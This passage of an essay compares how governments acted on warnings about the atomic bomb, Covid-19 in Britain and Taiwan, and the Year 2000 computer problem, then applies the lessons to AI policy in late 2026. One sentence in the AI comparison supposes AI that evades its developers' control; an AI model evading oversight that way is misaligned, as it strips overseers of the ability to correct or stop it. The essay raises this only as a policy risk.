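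Britain's MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had started "with more skepticism than belief" about an atomic bomb, but it changed its mind. It built on calculations by two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had worked out that a bomb needed only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. The committee estimated that 25 pounds would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It thought a plant costing about £5 million could produce enough for three bombs a month, and that the first material could be ready by the end of 1943. It admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale.

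The predicted date was more than a year too early. But Bush now had a method, a cost estimate and a schedule from people who had not started out as enthusiasts. He could dispute each of these, which is hard to do with a prediction of disaster that gives no details.

The British had also sent their reports to Briggs and heard almost nothing back. In late August Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to Washington to find out why. He said later that Briggs had locked the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. Smyth says that Bush and Conant had already seen a draft of the British report informally that summer, so popular versions of the story give Oliphant too much credit for alerting America, though he certainly roused other physicists.

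By then Bush headed a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and reported directly to the president. On 9 October he gave Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace the British findings and stressed how uncertain they were. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but to come back to him before starting production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Roosevelt also limited discussion of policy to six people, including himself.

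The decision seems to date from the October 1941 meeting. Reed points out that the historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson place it there. People often date it to a note that Roosevelt scribbled to Bush in January 1942, but according to Smyth, Conant had already told the uranium scientists about the "all out" effort on 6 December, a day before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The war then removed the limits on money. In May 1942 the project's leaders could not tell which of four ways of making bomb material would work, so they recommended pursuing all four.

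The British report had no effect while only Briggs had it. Bush had a new organisation and access to Roosevelt in May and July 1941, but did not press for a bomb on the strength of the academy's reviews. When Bush got the British estimate, the president approved a larger effort within three months. So a credible estimate and a route to the president both seem to have been necessary. But this is one case, and Germany had invaded the Soviet Union that June, which must have made officials in Washington more willing to take risks.

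The October meeting came 26 months after Einstein's letter, the production decision eight months after that, and the bombing of Hiroshima another 38 months later. Frisch and Peierls did their calculation in early 1940, so a government that wanted a feasibility estimate first could have acted at most about a year and a half sooner.

The warning was also only half right. Its physics was correct, but Gosling notes that Germany ended the war little closer to a bomb than it had been at the start. Roosevelt responded by building the weapon. This precedent is encouraging for someone who wants the United States to reach superintelligence before China, but not for someone like Christiano, who wants companies to slow down, because the government moved quickly to develop the technology it had been warned about.

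### Covid-19, January to March 2020

The British government had much more information than Roosevelt and much less time. The table compares its actions with those of Taiwan, which had the same early reports from China.

| Date | Taiwan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Begins inspecting passengers from Wuhan | |
| 20 January 2020 | Activates its epidemic command centre | |
| 24 January | Bans exports of surgical masks | Holds its first emergency meeting on the virus |
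| 31 January | | Confirms its first two cases |
| 6 February | Bars visitors from mainland China and rations masks | |
| 2 March | | Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chairs his first emergency meeting on it |
| 12 March | | Stops testing most people outside hospital |
| 16 March | | Advises people to avoid unnecessary contact |
| 23 March | | Orders a lockdown |

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on these decisions, published in November 2025, calls February 2020 a "lost month". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that Johnson chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, that month, and that the government's work on the virus slowed during the school half-term holiday.

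In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett says that all four governments of the UK knew that up to 80% of the population might catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, with very many deaths, but failed to appreciate the danger. Officials can know a worst-case figure without expecting it to happen. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the worst case for Britain had been 65,000 deaths, and about 460 people died. Johnson's government was also busy that month with a cabinet reshuffle and the aftermath of Brexit. Ministers seem to have only half believed the warning and also given it low priority, and the published findings don't show how much each mattered.

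### Why a few weeks mattered so much

On 16 March the government's scientific advisers thought cases were doubling every five or six days. A week later they estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three or four days. Their first estimate was wrong by only a couple of days, but it made a dangerous epidemic look manageable. Over two weeks, cases grow about sixfold if they double every 5.5 days and 16-fold if they double every 3.5 days.

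Deaths were an even worse guide, because people who die of Covid-19 typically caught it about three weeks earlier. With a 3.5-day doubling time, infections grow 64-fold in three weeks. Britain had recorded 335 deaths by the day of the lockdown, a small number for a country of 67 million, but those deaths reflected infections from around the start of March. By the time a government saw the harm, the epidemic was already many times larger.

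The government had a plan, but it was for influenza. Its 2011 strategy said that nobody could stop a new pandemic flu virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources, so it concentrated on treating the sick and keeping services running until a vaccine arrived. That was defensible for flu, because flu spreads very quickly and factories already made vaccines and antiviral drugs for it. But the strategy left out finding infected people early and isolating them and their contacts, which was the most useful measure against a coronavirus with no drug or vaccine. The Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

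The shortage of tracing staff resulted from the plan. In mid-February, England's public health agency could trace the contacts of about five new cases a week, and its modellers thought it might be able to increase this to 50. But when cases double every 3.5 days, they grow tenfold in less than 12 days, enough to cancel out that increase. When the government gave up most community testing on 12 March, it had few ways left to slow the virus except keeping people apart.

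### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett said that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000 (RNZ, 2025). These numbers match a 2021 model by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London, which put actual deaths at 48,600 and estimated 25,600 with the earlier lockdown, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400. The earlier lockdown might therefore have prevented roughly 10,000 to 33,000 deaths, but people who quote the 23,000 usually leave out the range.

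A 48% reduction is a moderate estimate. If cases had doubled every 3.5 days throughout that week, locking down seven days sooner would have meant a quarter as many infections at lockdown and perhaps 75% fewer deaths. A 48% reduction corresponds to a doubling time of more than seven days, so the estimate already allows for the epidemic having slowed before 23 March.

Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates on which people died and inferred that fatal infections were probably already falling when the lockdown began. If he is right, much of the decline came from people staying at home voluntarily, and the legal order had a smaller effect than the Imperial model implies. The model also assumes that the public would have obeyed as readily a week earlier, when the country had recorded far fewer deaths.

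Another objection is that the count stops in July 2020, and some people whom an earlier lockdown would have protected in the spring would have caught the virus in the autumn. But by then doctors had better treatments, and vaccination began in December, so delaying an infection would still have saved lives.

Wood's argument is a stronger objection to the lockdown than to acting early. If the voluntary measures of 16 March were what worked, taking them a week sooner would presumably have saved many lives too. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports the Inquiry's view that a lockdown might have been avoidable if voluntary distancing and isolation had begun before that date. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports its view that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 undoubtedly saved lives. The Inquiry also found that they left lasting scars, especially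 on children, so a government that acts late may need a harsher measure that does more harm.

### Why Taiwan was faster

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, in which its hospitals suffered badly, Taiwan created a permanent command centre and passed laws setting out what officials could do in an outbreak. It had no secret knowledge of the Covid virus, but Jason Wang, Chun Ng and Robert Brook counted at least 124 measures it took in the five weeks from 20 January 2020. One linked health insurance records to travel records, so doctors could see whether a patient had been to Wuhan. Taiwan had seven Covid deaths that year among more than 23 million people, and no national lockdown.

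Britain could not have copied all of this in January 2020, because much of Taiwan's speed came from work it had done years before. Taiwan also benefited from being an island with no land borders and from its government's distrust of reassurances from Beijing. Its success did not fully last. By early 2023 more than 15,000 people there had died of Covid, most of them after the Omicron variant arrived, though the death rate was still far lower than Britain's. Delaying the spread was very valuable because vaccines became available in the meantime.

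### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or shut down. Specialists had warned about this since the 1970s, and the Social Security Administration started work on its own systems in 1989. Most of the government left the problem until the late 1990s, even though the deadline had been known for about 20 years.

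In November 1997 Senator Robert Bennett suggested that President Bill Clinton appoint someone to take charge of the Year 2000 computer problem. Three months later, 23 months before the deadline, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and brought John Koskinen back to government to run it. Koskinen had spent three years as deputy director for management at the White House budget office (White House, *Press Briefing by John Koskinen*, 1998), so he knew how agencies worked and whom to call.

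Each agency was responsible for repairing its own computers, and the budget office published quarterly figures on how many critical systems were ready. A House subcommittee under Representative Stephen Horn turned the figures into letter grades, which newspapers printed. The government's overall grade rose from a D in late 1998 to a B+ a year later. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money, and the federal government spent about $8.5 billion in all.

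The grades measured work done rather than danger. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) admitted after ten hearings that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January, because the data did not exist. By November Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. Koskinen's staff watched events around the clock from 30 December to 3 January and had little to do. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reports that the council stayed until the end of March in case computers mishandled the leap day. It then closed, which few government bodies do when their job is finished.

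The government met the deadline largely because the task suited it. Every agency knew the date, and engineers knew how to find and change two-digit years, though the work was tedious. Nobody had to give up power or money, and software companies and consultants made a lot of money from the repairs. Officials were unlikely to lose their jobs for doing too much, but if they did too little, they risked a failure on a day when journalists around the world would be looking for one.

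### Was the money necessary?

That last incentive is a good reason to suspect overspending. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concludes that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent worldwide was unproductive or misdirected. His main evidence is that countries that did almost nothing were unaffected. He also complained in a 2005 blog post, *Mini Y2K on the way*, that Australia had spent $12 billion with essentially no proper research into the risk.

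Officials saw the quiet weekend as proof that the work had paid off. They called it "a major managerial accomplishment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000). In an interview that January, Koskinen said the lack of disruption showed that the repairs had worked, not that the danger had been imaginary (USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000)).

Both sides would expect a quiet January, so it doesn't show which side is right. Quiggin's comparison between countries is the right sort of evidence, but it has two problems. Poorer countries relied less on computers, and late starters benefited from other people's spending because they could install repaired software that companies had developed for American and British customers. These objections apply less to Italy, a rich country that prepared late and had no serious trouble either. Quiggin is probably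 right that many organisations spent too much.

He is less convincing if he means that governments should have waited for failures in every system. Suppose that repairing a system in advance costs 1 and that an unrepaired system has a 5% chance of failing. A shop that would lose 5 if its till failed has an expected loss of only 0.25 from waiting, so it should fix the till only if it breaks. A power company that would lose 500 has an expected loss of 25, so it should make the repair in advance. According to Quiggin's *Y2K*, an American evaluation similarly concluded that "fix on failure" had been the right approach for small businesses. Some important systems did fail. One failure disabled part of the Pentagon's processing of spy satellite data for several hours, despite years of repairs.

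Some officials had called for calm beforehand. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that the Australian Treasury was puzzled that anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risks. The Treasury expected firms to prepare on their own because they knew exactly when the problem would come, and it thought the most immediate threat was a loss of confidence. It also thought the new equipment might raise productivity, in which case some of the spending was useful even if the old machines would have kept working.

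Quiggin contrasts the Year 2000 problem with climate change, on which governments have not acted vigorously despite decades of research. This suggests that the quality of the evidence did not determine how much governments did. It may have mattered more that the Year 2000 problem had a known date and a dull technical fix that no one opposed.

### How short AI timelines compare

The last column describes AI policy in the United States at the start of December 2026.

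| | Uranium | Covid-19 in Britain | Year 2000 | Short AI timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | No | No, but case counts gave some guide | Yes | No |
| Agreed remedy | Not until mid-1941 | No, the plan was for flu | Yes | No |
| Single owner | Bush, from mid-1941 | Unclear until March | Koskinen | Partly |
| Visible harm | None from uranium | Abroad from January | Very little | Some, but no deaths |
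| Powerful opponents | Few | Some | None | Yes |

Short AI timelines look least like the Year 2000 problem. Nobody knows the date, and people who agree about the danger disagree about what to do. "Partly" in the table refers to Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Koskinen had only one task, while Clayton also runs the intelligence agencies, and his group has to weigh safety against the American lead. Koskinen's published grades would still be easy to copy. Without any new law, someone could grade the six companies every quarter on the controls and audits they promised in the White House accord.

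The uranium warning is a closer match to today's warnings about AI. In 1939, as now, a few technical people warned of something that nobody had built, and equally qualified colleagues thought it remote or impossible. The government asked for more evidence and provided little money. But the uranium scientists wanted the government to start a programme that hardly anyone stood to lose by, while Kokotajlo wants it to restrain companies that already earn billions from AI. Bush's direct access to Roosevelt was also valuable partly because no rival had it, whereas technology executives can phone Trump too, as Garcia described.

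AI policy also has nothing quite like the MAUD report. METR's report on Anthropic measured the speed of progress but proposed no remedy, while RAND's strategy proposes remedies with little detail on their costs. An equivalent would need to come from an initially sceptical group with full access to company data, and to list measures with their costs and completion dates. Such a report might persuade a president who ignores forecasts. It would be just as useful if the group concluded that the danger is further away than the forecasters think.

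AI resembles Covid-19 in its timing. If AI abilities keep doubling, the harm officials can see will lag behind what the newest models can do, because companies test models privately before releasing them. The June testing order may also repeat the flu plan's mistake, since it prepares for cyberattacks but could leave agencies without the means to deal with AI that evades its developers' control.

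AI is advancing more slowly than Covid spread, but the extra time does not help much if governments' response is slower still. Covid doubled twice in about a week in March 2020, whereas the length of tasks AI can complete takes almost nine months to double twice on METR's measure. Britain's lockdown became law three days after Johnson announced it, but the EU's rules for general-purpose AI took more than five years to get from the first proposal to enforcement.

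### Warnings that came to nothing

These comparisons could mislead badly because the three cases aren't a random sample. Uranium and Covid-19 are famous because the danger, or at least the technology, was real. Any delay looks like a blunder once the outcome is known. People who worry about AI tend to mention Covid-19, while those who consider the worry hype tend to mention the Year 2000 problem, and both groups can find as many examples as they like.

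To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that experts issue 100 grave warnings, of which 10 are correct, and that people remember nine of the correct ones and nine of the 90 false ones. Half of the warnings they remember were correct, compared with a tenth of all warnings. Someone who judged a new warning by the remembered ones would put *p*, the chance that the danger is real, at 50% instead of 10%. As in the worked example on acting early, that estimate would justify spending five times as much.

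In 1976 the American government acted quickly on a warning of a pandemic that never came. In February scientists found a swine flu virus at an army base where a young soldier had died. About six weeks later President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole country. Doctors vaccinated more than 40 million people before reports of a paralysing nerve disease led the government to stop in December. Ford acted faster than Roosevelt did on uranium, so speed is a poor measure of how well a government handles warnings. A programme like Ford's also makes people less likely to believe the next warning.

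Fears about a rival's progress have also been exaggerated in the past. The German bomb programme was much weaker than American scientists feared. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. Two examples prove little, and I could be wrong to group them, since American intelligence also underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. But they are worth remembering when someone says that China is about to reach superintelligence.

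Selection can also hide successes. If a government heeds a true warning and prevents the harm, the warning may later look false, as some of the Year 2000 warnings may have. So some forgotten warnings were right, and nobody can work out from anecdotes what share of all warnings were.

*Warnings*, a 2017 book by the former White House official Richard Clarke and the security adviser R. P. Eddy, illustrates the difficulty. Clarke and Eddy studied experts who had correctly predicted disasters but were ignored by officials, including one who foresaw the flooding of New Orleans. They listed features these cases shared and applied the list to people giving warnings at the time, one of them about AI. But a feature helps identify true warnings only if false ones have it less often. If most people who predict catastrophe are technical experts whom officials ignore, being an ignored expert is no evidence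 of being right. The case of Sims and the navy's guns has the same weakness.

Three cases are also far too few to show which feature matters most. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and the table contains three of them. The Year 2000 effort had a fixed date, an agreed remedy, one owner and no opponents, so we cannot tell from it whether two of these would have been enough.

A fairer test would start from a list written before the outcomes were known. Britain has published a register of national risks since 2008, and the US Government Accountability Office has kept a list of high-risk federal programmes since 1990. Researchers could take every entry from a given year, record what the government did about it, and check how many of the dangers came about. This would include forgotten warnings. It would still leave out dangers that officials had not thought of, and Britain's register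 did not list AI as a separate risk until 2023.
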